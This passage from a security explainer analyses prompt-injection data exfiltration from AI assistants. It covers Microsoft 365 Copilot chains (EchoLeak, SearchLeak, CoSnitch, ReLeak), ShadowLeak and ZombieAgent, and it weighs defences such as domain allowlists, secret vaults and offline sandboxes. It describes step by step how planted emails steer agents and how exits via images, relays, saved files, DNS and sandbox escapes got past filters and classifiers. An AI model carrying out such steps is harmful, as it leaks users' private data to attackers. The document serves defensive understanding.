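A separate store is the simplest protection against leaks, and in the credential study it was the only arrangement that removed exposure completely. Owner filters are more flexible, but labeling an entry with one user's name is too crude if that person belongs to several groups. Suppose Sara tells the assistant something in a private refunds channel and later asks it a question in a channel that the whole desk can read. She is allowed to see the earlier note, but her colleagues are not. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking, before the software builds the context, whether everyone in the current audience is allowed to see an entry.

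That check is safer before the model reads the entry than after it writes an answer, because the model can't reveal a fact it never received. Some systems instead have a second model judge whether the task needs each retrieved memory. In *HEAMS* (2026), such a check greatly reduced leaks of private details with a small loss of helpfulness. It can support an ownership rule, but it is open to errors of judgement that comparing account numbers avoids.

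Summaries make ownership harder to establish. Software that examines only the finished note might treat an average of private salaries as harmless. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) therefore uses a record of the data behind each result to decide who may reuse that result. In a simulation, this method leaked nothing and still allowed reuse, while a system without memory also leaked nothing but allowed no reuse. The rule guarantees zero leaks when the record is complete, so the simulation is little evidence of how often a real system would lose track of a source. Information-flow labels, covered in a later section, apply the same idea to an agent's actions.

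Stored notes need a fixed expiry date. Lin and colleagues warn that a system that keeps recently or frequently used notes may preserve poisoned ones and discard good ones. If every use of Max's note postpones its expiry, the note will never expire at a busy support desk.

Deletion has to reach whatever the model derived from an entry, and this can erase much of the system's memory. Lin and colleagues report an experiment by Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane with a system that erases everything recorded as derived from a deleted item. When the model had summarised whole sessions, deleting 1 per cent of the conversation turns erased 73.0 per cent of the derived memories, and a score for answering questions from the remaining memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model had summarised four turns at a time, the deletion erased only 3.8 per cent, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. An operator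 who expects to purge entries after an incident should therefore keep notes short and their sources separate.

### Memory that a team has to share

Partitioning can't protect the support desk's procedures, because Tom needs to use what the assistant learned in Sara's sessions. Separate stores would keep Max's note away from Tom, but also all the useful notes from Sara's sessions. With a shared store, every ownership check would correctly allow Tom to read Max's note.

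The shop can still divide the memory by content. Facts about Ben belong in a store that the software opens only for Ben's case. Procedures can go into the shared store, as long as text from a ticket can't automatically become a procedure. The software could keep any note derived from Max's ticket attached to that ticket, and require a staff member to approve it before other sessions can use it. The reviewer would need to see the original text and its author, since the note alone looks like something Sara wrote.

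For shared code and workflows, Yang and colleagues suggest recording the user and task that produced each item, rechecking the item before someone else uses it, and generating new code from a cleaned description instead of copying the old code. These steps take time and make the memory less convenient. A shop could reserve them for procedures that affect customers' money, personal data or the links it sends them. The assistant could remember without them that Sara prefers short summaries, as long as it applies that preference only to her.

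## Routes by which data left Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attacker who has gotten text into the context, through a new email or an old note, still needs a way to get data out. Since 2024, outside researchers have found several ways to do this in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft had fixed each one by the time the details became public. Copilot is a useful case because it resembles Sara's assistant on a larger scale.

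Most of these routes rely on a web address with stolen data added to it, like the link that could carry Ben's phone number to Max. Requesting the address delivers the data, whether the request comes from the user's browser, with or without a click, or from one of Microsoft's own servers.

### A link with invisible text

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported a complete attack in February 2024. It had stopped working by July of that year and is now history, but later attacks reuse most of its parts. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on Rehberger's blog, describes the chain:

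1. The attacker sends the victim an email, or shares a document, that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The victim asks Copilot about the email or document.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot searches the victim's mailbox for other messages, without asking for approval.
4. Copilot writes the contents of a message into a link, using characters that the screen doesn't show.
5. The victim clicks the link, and the attacker's server receives the message.

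Rehberger's demonstrations extracted sales figures and the one-time codes that confirm a login to Slack.

The invisible characters are "tags" from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character. Tags mirror ordinary letters and digits but have no visible form, so the victim saw a short, harmless-looking address. The planted email included an encoded sample for the model to imitate, which helped it produce this unusual encoding.

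Rehberger needed the victim to click because Microsoft had already closed an easier route after he reported it. In 2023, Bing Chat displayed images automatically, so data could leave in an image's address without a click.

Microsoft at first underrated the 2024 attack because it saw only one part. Rehberger reported the invisible characters on 17 January, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. In the full attack, these characters hid the stolen data from the victim, though the low rating may be fair for a display quirk alone. After Rehberger reported the whole chain on 10 February, Microsoft opened a case within three days. It later asked for time until the end of May, and in mid-May it was still working on what it called a comprehensive fix. Rehberger presented the attack publicly on 24 August.

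Rehberger had advised Microsoft to stop displaying the invisible characters, to stop Copilot from using tools automatically, and ideally to stop displaying links. The only change visible from outside was that Copilot no longer showed links, and prompt injection still worked. Microsoft didn't reply when Rehberger asked what it had done.

### EchoLeak, step by step

In January 2025, Aim Labs found an attack chain that needed no click from the user. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' disclosure. Microsoft had safeguards at several stages, but each depended on an assumption that the attacker could make false.

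The attack began with an email that contained only text, so spam and malware filters were unlikely to stop it. Microsoft also ran a classifier to catch prompt injections in incoming content, but it could recognize only instructions that read as if they were meant for an AI system. It missed the attacker's instructions because they were phrased as an ordinary business request to the employee.

The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question whose search retrieved it. Copilot placed it in the context beside internal files and messages. No access rule failed, as in the support desk case, but the design relied on the assumption that anything in an employee's mailbox could safely share a context with anything else the employee could open.

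The planted text also made Copilot omit the email from its answer, so an employee checking where the answer came from would have found no sign of an outside message. The attack on Slack AI also hid its source. Both attacks broke the assumption that an answer's stated sources include everything that shaped it.

Next, Copilot had to write the stolen data into a link. Copilot's answers are in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, and a filter removed external links before the user saw the answer. The filter caught links in the usual form, in which the address comes straight after the link text. It missed reference-style links, which have a short label there and give the address further down, like a footnote.

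With that step alone, the attack still needed the user to click, as Rehberger's did. But Markdown images can use the same reference style, and a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page. An answer could therefore send data just by appearing on the screen. The safeguards had focused on the risk of a user clicking a link.

Copilot's content security policy allowed the browser to load images only from approved domains, and the attacker's server wasn't on the list. But the list did include a Microsoft Teams domain hosting a service that fetched previews of other web pages and would request any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server, which the policy could not prevent. Aim Labs had also explored a similar relay through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, before settling on Teams.

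The relay also made the theft harder for the company to notice. Monitoring its employees' browsers would have shown a request to Microsoft, which is normal for people using Microsoft's products.

Aim Labs reported the chain privately. Microsoft began repairs by April and finished them in May. It made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public advisory and Aim Labs' disclosure followed on 11 June 2025.

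According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These options go further because they keep out all of the attacker's text, but they also exclude legitimate mail from customers and suppliers. If an email describes a link in ordinary words, a model can still compose that link itself, so stripping links only helps alongside a filter on the answers.

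Rehberger had extracted mail from Microsoft 365 Copilot a year before EchoLeak, with an attack that needed one click by the victim. EchoLeak needed no click, but both were researchers' demonstrations. Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known case in which prompt injection caused real data exfiltration from a production AI system is therefore too strong.

### Links that carry a prompt

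In the summer of 2026, Varonis, a data-security company, disclosed two attacks that began with a click on a crafted link. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, calendars and files. It combined three flaws:

- The link opened Copilot with the attacker's prompt already in the address. Varonis calls this parameter-to-prompt injection, a parameter being a value that a web address passes to the page.
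- The page could display HTML that the attacker had caused to appear in the answer. This was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two steps finishes first.
- A Microsoft server could be made to request an address of the attacker's choosing, which security engineers call server-side request forgery. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, identifies the relay as Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

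One click on a link could expose login codes, emails, meeting details and files. The link led to a real microsoft.com address, so tools that judge links by their domain were unlikely to flag it, as The Next Web pointed out.

Microsoft assigned the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated the flaw critical. Its scores on the usual ten-point scale were lower than that rating suggests. Microsoft gave it 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). A company that prioritizes flaws by score alone would have ranked SearchLeak below many routine bugs.

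The other attack, CoSnitch, targeted the Copilot chatbot on Microsoft's public website rather than the office assistant. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Copilot explained each refusal, and the researchers used each explanation to choose their next question. They eventually created a link that made Copilot run a prompt of their choosing as soon as someone clicked it.

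At first the prompt could reach only what the victim had shared with Copilot in conversations. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar, it could reach those too. Microsoft lists the flaws together as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8. Varonis reported them in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them in mid-August 2026 but didn't say how. TechRadar guesses that Copilot now explains less about its safeguards. That would slow down future researchers but wouldn't by itself stop a link from running a prompt.

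EchoLeak worked because the model treated a stranger's email as though the user had written it. With a crafted link, the application itself puts the attacker's words where the user's request belongs, so the model correctly treats them as a request. Even a model that never followed instructions in emails would still follow the link's prompt. This attack is closer to the forged click that made Claude for Chrome start a task, and strictly speaking it isn't indirect prompt injection.

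This makes prompts delivered through links easier to defend against than planted text. The application can fill in the prompt and wait for the user to read it and press Enter, or it can refuse prompts from links altogether. Ordinary software can enforce either rule, whatever the model does. It can't apply a similar rule to planted text, because an email assistant has to read mail from strangers.

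The victim's role also differs. If Max sends Sara a link that opens her assistant with a request for Ben's address, she has to click it, and training or a link filter might stop her. If Max puts the instructions in his ticket instead, they take effect when somebody at the desk asks the assistant about late parcels, without anyone doing anything unusual. The address can leak through the same routes in both cases, so restricting replies and links protects against both.

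One part of CoSnitch did involve planted text. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a prepared web page, instructions on the page could enter Copilot's permanent memory. Varonis found that these instructions remained after the user changed their password, ended all sessions and re-enrolled their device, which are the usual steps after a break-in.

### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, the team that found EchoLeak when it was called Aim Labs and had a different owner.

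All three chains begin as EchoLeak did, but they differ in how the data leaves Copilot. The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions, which the employee doesn't need to open. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, its search retrieves the email, and Copilot follows the instructions with access to everything the employee can read. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of the chains.

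#### An image fetched by Bing

Copilot put confidential information into the URL of an image in its answer. The browser automatically loaded the image through Bing, whose servers then requested the attacker's URL with the data in it. Microsoft fixed this vulnerability, CVE-2026-124115, on 15 November. EchoLeak's last step worked the same way but relayed the data through a different Microsoft service.

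Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June, and Antipov notes that it had used a similar Bing channel. Cato reported its own version between 29 July and 20 August, so a route through Bing still worked after the SearchLeak repair. It kept working until five months after the idea became public. Microsoft may have repaired one of SearchLeak's other two flaws, or blocked only one way of using Bing. Either would have stopped SearchLeak as Varonis described it.

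#### A link in a saved file

Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint. The planted email made it save a file containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers requested the link when they processed the file in the background. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) lists the vulnerability as CVE-2026-124132, repaired on 11 November.

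In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the file. Controls on what the chat window displays can't stop this, because the request that sends the data doesn't come from the chat window. An employee who notices something odd and closes the chat can't stop it either. A map of the kind described earlier would probably list "save a document" as storage, but data can also leave this way if another program follows the links in the saved document. The team that built the assistant may not know that such a program exists.

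#### Network access from a closed sandbox

For calculations and data analysis, Copilot writes Python code and runs it in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what the code can access. Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. Cato's researchers got around this isolation, and the code then sent data directly to an outside server, without a relay and without a link or image that could have been blocked. The severity score of this flaw, CVE-2026-78501, rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on 17 September.

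The sandbox is the only one of the three cases where the rule itself was sound. A sandbox with no network access is a strong protection, but Microsoft had built this one with a flaw. In the Bing and saved-file cases, Microsoft's services fetched web addresses as designed, but nobody had considered that an assistant could write those addresses on an attacker's behalf.

Researchers have found other sandbox flaws too. In August, Lahav (2026) had shown in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that a malicious document could lead to an escape from Copilot's sandbox and let an attacker send Copilot one prompt after another. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a bypass in a related product that let a malicious skill send out mail, files and chat history. Before relying on a supplier's promise of isolation, an operator should try to reach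 an outside server from inside the sandbox. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter that Cato attacked, though nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

#### How Cato and Microsoft responded

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. The sandbox repair therefore took between four and seven weeks, and the other two repairs took between 12 and 16 weeks. Microsoft made all the changes on its own servers and said in its advisory that customers need to do nothing. When Cato published, the public records for two of the three CVE numbers were still empty, so outsiders couldn't see how Microsoft rated those flaws.

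Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in a harsh verdict. But a year after EchoLeak, an outside email could still direct Copilot's work and an image could carry the result away, which supports the complaint.

Cato also found the flaws with AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt under the researchers' guidance. Varonis had done something similar by hand with CoSnitch. An attacker can automate this work too, so it takes less effort to look for routes that the last fix left open.

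### The cases compared

| Case | Entry | What the victim did | Exit | Safeguard that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger's chain | Email or shared document | Asked Copilot about it, then clicked a link | Link with data in invisible characters | None on automatic searches; the display hid the data | By July 2024; links apparently no longer shown |
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Image relayed by Teams | Injection classifier, link filter, list of approved domains | May 2025 |
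| SearchLeak | Prompt in a link | Clicked the link | Request relayed by Bing | Handling of prompts in links and of HTML in answers | By mid-June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Prompt in a link; web page for the memory flaw | Clicked the link, or asked for a summary of the page | Data sent to the attacker's server | Copilot's refusals; no confirmation before the prompt ran | August 2026, method not published |
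| ReLeak, image | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Image relayed by Bing | Injection protections; limits on where images load from | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved file | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Link requested during background processing | Injection protections; none on links in saved files | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, sandbox | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Direct connection from running code | Injection protections; network isolation | 17 September 2026 |

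The seven rows differ almost entirely in how the data left. In five of them, an email is enough to get the attacker's text into Copilot, and in four of those five the victim does nothing beyond using Copilot as intended.

### Repairing one exit at a time

Each fix seems to have stopped the attack it was made for, but none stopped the next one. After Microsoft blocked automatic images in Bing Chat, Rehberger used a link instead. Copilot then stopped showing links, but Aim Labs found a form of link and image that the filter didn't recognise and relayed the data through Teams. After Microsoft fixed that, researchers found a relay through Bing, and then another after Microsoft fixed SearchLeak.

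Closing one route by which data can leave breaks the lethal trifecta only if no other route is open, and the number of routes grows as the product gains features. Customers want saved files and code execution, and each gave Cato a new way to get data out.

This record makes the fixes look less effective than they are, because researchers publish the attacks that work. Nobody knows how many attempts failed against the link filter or the list of approved domains. The attacks have also become harder to build. Rehberger needed only a clickable link and some unusual characters, while EchoLeak had to get past a classifier, a filter and a content security policy, and one of the ReLeak chains required breaking out of a sandbox. These obstacles make more work for an attacker, although AI agents are now reducing that work.

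After EchoLeak, Microsoft could have checked every approved domain for services that fetch other addresses, instead of dealing with the Teams service alone. Microsoft hasn't described its repairs in enough detail to show whether it tried, but if it did, the search missed Bing. Customers learn that a chain no longer works but usually not which step Microsoft changed, so they can't infer from "patched" that a relay is closed or that Copilot now handles outside email differently.

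Customers also had to wait for Microsoft's fixes, which took just under five months for Rehberger's chain, about four for EchoLeak and eight for CoSnitch. Until each fix arrived, customers who had limited what Copilot could read had the least to lose. Restricting the support desk's lookups to the current ticket would protect the shop in the same way, whichever route an attacker found next.

### No reported victims

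No one has reported that criminals used EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak against real victims, and Varonis found no sign of abuse of CoSnitch. The evidence is stronger for EchoLeak than for ReLeak. Microsoft, which runs the servers that would have relayed the data, found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak when it published, but it can't search Microsoft's logs.

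A victim would probably not have noticed the leak. The email could be unread, the answer might show nothing worse than a broken image, and the request to the attacker came from Microsoft's network in most of the zero-click chains. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) suggests that investigators compare four records: outside emails from the period, Copilot answers that contain image addresses, the browser's outgoing requests, and the log of what Copilot searched. That comparison would detect a leak through the Bing image. The browser sent nothing when data left through the saved file or the sandbox, so a company would also need the files that Copilot created and a record of the code it ran.

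## Closing the routes out

After researchers found ways to get data out of Copilot, Microsoft closed them. A builder can review the possible routes out of a system before releasing it. For each route, the builder needs to know which program sends the data, because a control works only if it covers that program.

| Exit | What sends the data | Main control | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The browser, on display | Load no outside images | Pictures from the web |
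| Link in an answer | The browser after a click, or a chat app's preview | Show only links that software has built | Clickable sources |
| Web request by the agent | The operator's or provider's server | A list of approved destinations | Open browsing |
| Tool that sends or writes | The tool's own service | Fixed recipients, or no such tool | Forwarding and new contacts |
| Generated file | Any program that opens or processes it | Strip outside links and images | Live links in documents |
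| Running code | The sandbox | No network, including name lookups | Live data and new software packages |

Data that never enters the context needs none of these controls, so the work starts there.

### Keeping secrets out of the context

Suppose Sara's assistant tracks parcels through a delivery company's service, which requires an API key. In a vault design, the model only names a connector, and ordinary software outside the model attaches the key to the outgoing request. The key never enters the model's context, so Max's text can't make the model reveal it.

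Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault that their own company sells. On 27 September 2026 they ran code in the sandbox where the product's agents work, and looked for the API key in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and the headers of a request they had prepared for GitHub. They didn't find it, but the request still succeeded, so the vault must have added the key later. They also sent requests to OpenAI's API and to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive. OpenAI rejected its request because it had no key, and the echoes contained none. All 16 checks gave the result they had specified in advance.

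A second connector, to the economic database FRED, failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but somebody has to set up and test each provider's login format. The tests therefore showed a successful login for only one connector. The researchers didn't test redirects, which might carry a key from an approved site to another one, and they didn't run a prompt injection against an agent.

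A vault protects the key from theft but not from misuse. If the key lets the agent cancel deliveries, Max's text may still get it to cancel Ben's. Kenney and colleagues judged that, on a risk scale that runs to 25, the vault lowered the risk of a pasted secret from 25 to 4, but the risk of a connector with excessive rights only from 20 to 15. These are estimates, not measurements, but the difference makes sense because a vault doesn't change what a key permits.

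The model needs to read much of the support desk's data, including Ben's complaint, but the shop can keep some personal details from it, as it does with keys. The model writes a placeholder where an address belongs, and software replaces it with the address on the recipient's record. If Max's text makes the model insert an address in a reply to him, he gets his own. The model can't notice a misspelt address under this setup, but most shops could accept that.

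### Links and images in answers

An assistant that displays only plain text gives the browser nothing to fetch. If staff need links, software can build them from a ticket number, so the model never writes any part of the address. Either rule would have stopped the leaks through Slack AI's links and EchoLeak's images. Showing a web address as text that the user must copy is weaker, because a user who copies it and opens it still sends the data.

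These rules protect only the window they apply to. Messaging apps often fetch a preview of any link they receive, so a link from an agent can leak data before anyone clicks it. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent usable through messaging apps, was exposed to this by default on Telegram. Willison (2024) noted that Slack lets developers turn off previews for the messages an app posts.

Builders also forget that email displays the assistant's output. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and Willison reports that outside images in those messages loaded when the user opened them. The image addresses could include links for downloading the user's files without a login. The filter therefore has to run on everything the assistant produces, wherever it will appear.

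### Approved destinations and how they fail

Attackers can word an instruction in endless ways, but most applications need to contact only a few outside servers. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, from trackr.live, argues that the outgoing request is therefore a better place for a security boundary than the prompt.

An experiment supports this. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, a secret and a tool for making web requests, and asked it to summarise a page containing planted instructions. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95 per cent of those its answer looked harmless. The researchers then tried several defences, with 30 runs each:

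| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 30 |
| Warning in the system instructions | 20 |
| Tags and warning | 17 |
| List of approved domains | 0 |

With the list of allowed domains in place, the model still tried to contact the attacker in every run, but the software blocked every attempt. That result is almost true by definition, since the attacker's domain wasn't on the list. Stronger models would probably do better with the warnings, but the list's result doesn't depend on the model.

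Filters that look for secrets in outgoing requests are less dependable. Lan and colleagues also had the planted text split the secret into four pieces, one per request, which a filter looking for a complete key would miss. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 96.7 to 26.3 per cent. The exact drop is doubtful, because they report an even lower figure for the first three requests combined, which is impossible under their own definition.

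An attacker may be able to use an allowed domain to reach a server that is not on the list. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that many legitimate sites redirect visitors to another address, so software that checks only the first domain will miss the second. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack that included such a redirect on claude.com. The software can instead check the destination of each redirect or refuse to follow redirects.

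That check doesn't help against a proxy, such as the approved Microsoft servers that relayed data in EchoLeak and ReLeak. An operator has to take any such server off the list or restrict what it will fetch.

Shared hosting, where anyone can open an account on a reputable company's domain, is harder to spot. Willison describes two examples besides the Google Form in the Superhuman attack. The default list of allowed domains in Google's coding tool Antigravity included webhook.site, which records requests for anyone who sets up a page there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor's planted text supplied the attacker's API key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the same route. A proxy that replaced any key in the request with the company's own would have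 kept the files in the company's account.

The software that compares addresses can also have bugs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once checked only whether a domain started with a trusted name, so an attacker could register a longer domain that started the same way and pass the check. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* lists version 1.0.111 as the fix.

The support desk would lose little from a short list, since its assistant needs only the shop's own systems and a few delivery companies, but the same list would make a research assistant nearly useless.

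### Tools with less to misuse

Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) explains the restrictions in a connector that lets an assistant handle email. In its "organise" setting, the assistant can file, label and draft messages, but the connector omits the five tools that send mail, so the user has to send each draft. The developer prefers omitting the tools to refusing calls to them, because a model may respond to a refusal with objections or workarounds but can't use a tool that the software doesn't provide.

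In the full setting, the connector checks where an address first appeared. The assistant can send mail to addresses from a message's header, such as the sender's, but not to an address that appeared only in the body or an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a settings file that the assistant can't change. Mail can go out only from the user's own addresses unless the user changes another setting.

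The recipient rule stops an email that says to forward the invoices to another address, but not one that asks the assistant to send them to the sender, because the attacker's address is in the header. At the support desk, a fixed recipient doesn't stop Max either, because he filed a ticket and will get the reply. The shop therefore still needs the restriction on lookups.

Read-only access stops the model from writing data where an attacker can read it, such as the ticket in the Supabase attack. But searching an outside service can still leak data, because the model chooses the search terms and the service receives them. Read-only tools are therefore safest when they query the operator's own systems. Read-only access also prevents the assistant from updating anything for users.

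### Generated files and running code

One of the ReLeak attacks sent data out through a link in a saved document. Before saving a file, software can remove external links, remote images and spreadsheet formulas that fetch data. This doesn't help if the assistant saves the file in a folder that an outsider can open, so the operator also has to set where files are saved.

The safest sandbox for running code has no network connection. Builders often block web traffic but still allow lookups through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a site's name into a numerical address. A lookup for any name under the attacker's domain reaches the attacker's name server, so code can send out stolen data by putting it in the first part of the name.

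Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports a hidden route out of the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. One malicious prompt could use it to leak a user's messages and uploaded files. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the route as DNS, and reports that OpenAI fixed it on 20 February and that there is no evidence of malicious use. A DNS server that answers only for approved names closes this route, as Haryati and Zychlinski found in their own sandbox (*Model-as-a-Trojan*, 2026).

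Without network access, users can't analyse live data or install packages as they go. The operator can install common packages beforehand, which is enough for most calculations.

### When the provider's servers send the data

A company that runs its own assistant can put controls on the chat window, the proxy and the sandbox. With a hosted assistant, the provider may own all three. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a 2025 attack in which the data never passed through the victim's device or the company's network.

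The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends several minutes searching and then writes a report. The victim had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent the victim an email about a staff restructuring that contained instructions formatting could hide from a human reader. When the victim asked Deep Research to research the day's mail, the agent took an employee's name and address from another message and opened a URL containing them. OpenAI's servers made that request, and nothing appeared on the victim's screen.

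The company's web gateway, device monitoring and browser settings could not detect the request. OpenAI already limited the addresses from which ChatGPT would display images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open. A builder who has restricted what the browser shows therefore needs a separate rule for what the server fetches.

The agent refused the researchers' first, plain requests. They eventually got it to encode the details by claiming this was for security, and to retry if the page failed to open. Radware reports that the final method worked in every repeated test. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes the same email text and gives a success rate of 50 per cent. Different versions of the email may explain the gap, and either rate would be enough for an attacker. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed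 it in early August.

Customers protect themselves mainly by choosing which accounts to connect to an agent that can also browse. Beyond that, they depend on the provider's restrictions.

### Link checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how an attacker could get around this with an email containing a ready-made link for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened the links one after another to spell out the stolen text, and numbering them by position preserved the order of the characters. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025.

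In January 2026, OpenAI published a stricter rule called Safe Url. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses that are already public, and ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if the crawler has recorded that exact address. Otherwise the software prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. An address containing Ben's phone number would be new, so it would fail the check even on a trusted domain. By March, OpenAI was also applying the check to its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

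An attacker can still use links that the crawler has already recorded. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 recorded pages, enough for one per letter and digit. OpenAI's paper acknowledges this.

Anthropic also prevents Claude from opening addresses it composed itself. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that came from the user's messages, the developer's tools or earlier web results, and none longer than 250 characters. Developers can also restrict the domains and cap the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default. Anthropic still advises against using the tool where Claude handles both untrusted text and sensitive data.

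In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed how an attacker could exploit links in pages that Claude had already fetched. Paul used his site to instruct Claude to find the user's profile by following links letter by letter, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer (Willison, 2026). Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links it found in fetched pages. However, if the shop's software passes Max's ticket to Claude as a tool result, any links in the ticket count as already seen, so the shop should also set a list of approved domains.

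### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 and began offering it on personal accounts, including free ones, in June, according to Willison (2026). It is an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data and will accept a less capable assistant.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* now describes the setting as limiting browsing to cached pages, which may be out of date. The setting also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web or downloading files for analysis, and prevents code in Canvas, its editing workspace, from using the network. Users can still upload files and generate images.

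On personal and small-business accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks both live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps when these conflict with its protections. In organisation-managed workspaces, administrators choose the apps, and Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable all of them. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. Even a trusted, read-only app can supply data for an attacker to steal.

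The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a personal user can turn it off for a single chat. A company that enables the setting for its finance team still has to review the team's apps and coding tools.

### How much a restricted channel can carry

A choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information. Base64url encodes data with 64 characters that are safe in web addresses, so each character carries 6 bits. If the model can write 2,000 characters of an address, one request can carry 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes, about a page of text. If it can only choose among 16 fixed links, one request can carry at most 4 bits.

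| What the model can choose | Bits per request | Requests for 1,500 bytes | Requests for a ten-digit phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 characters of an address | 12,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One of 1,000 fixed links | About 10 | 1,205 | 4 |
| One of 16 fixed links | 4 | 3,000 | 9 |
| One of two fixed links | 1 | 12,000 | 34 |

These are the minimum numbers of requests, assuming that the attacker sees them in order and the model encodes everything correctly. Replacing free text with 16 links makes stealing a mailbox impractical, but an attacker could still steal Ben's phone number. A 128-bit key would take only 32 requests, which is another reason to keep keys out of the context.

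Embrace The Red suggests stopping an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. With 16 links, this raises the minimum number of requests needed to leak the phone number only from nine to ten, because the order of the visits also carries information. The rule limits the total leak through those links to about 45 bits per session. If the attacker has a separate set of links for each position in the stolen data, as in ZombieAgent, the rule makes no difference.

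A cap on the number of requests works better, but five requests, each to one of 16 links, can still carry 20 bits, enough to single out one of about a million possibilities. Even one link can leak the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether Ben has asked for a refund, if the model opens it only when the answer is yes.

The same arithmetic applies to the support desk's replies. If the assistant writes freely, one reply can contain Ben's whole record. If it has to pick one of 16 standard replies, Max learns at most 4 bits from each reply, though he can file more tickets to learn more. The leak ends only if Ben's data can't affect which reply the assistant picks, for example because the software never put that data in the model call that handles Max's ticket.

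### Harm that needs no exit

Even with every route out closed, Max's ticket can make the assistant tell Sara that Ben's parcel has arrived. OpenAI similarly warns that in Lockdown Mode, instructions in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer. In one of Radware's ZombieAgent demonstrations, planted text altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful advice without any data leaving.

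The assistant may also have permission to do things that could hurt Ben, such as canceling his orders or closing his complaints. Max can try to trigger those actions with his text, and a list of approved destinations won't block the requests because they go to the shop's own systems.

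## Tracking and restricting information flow

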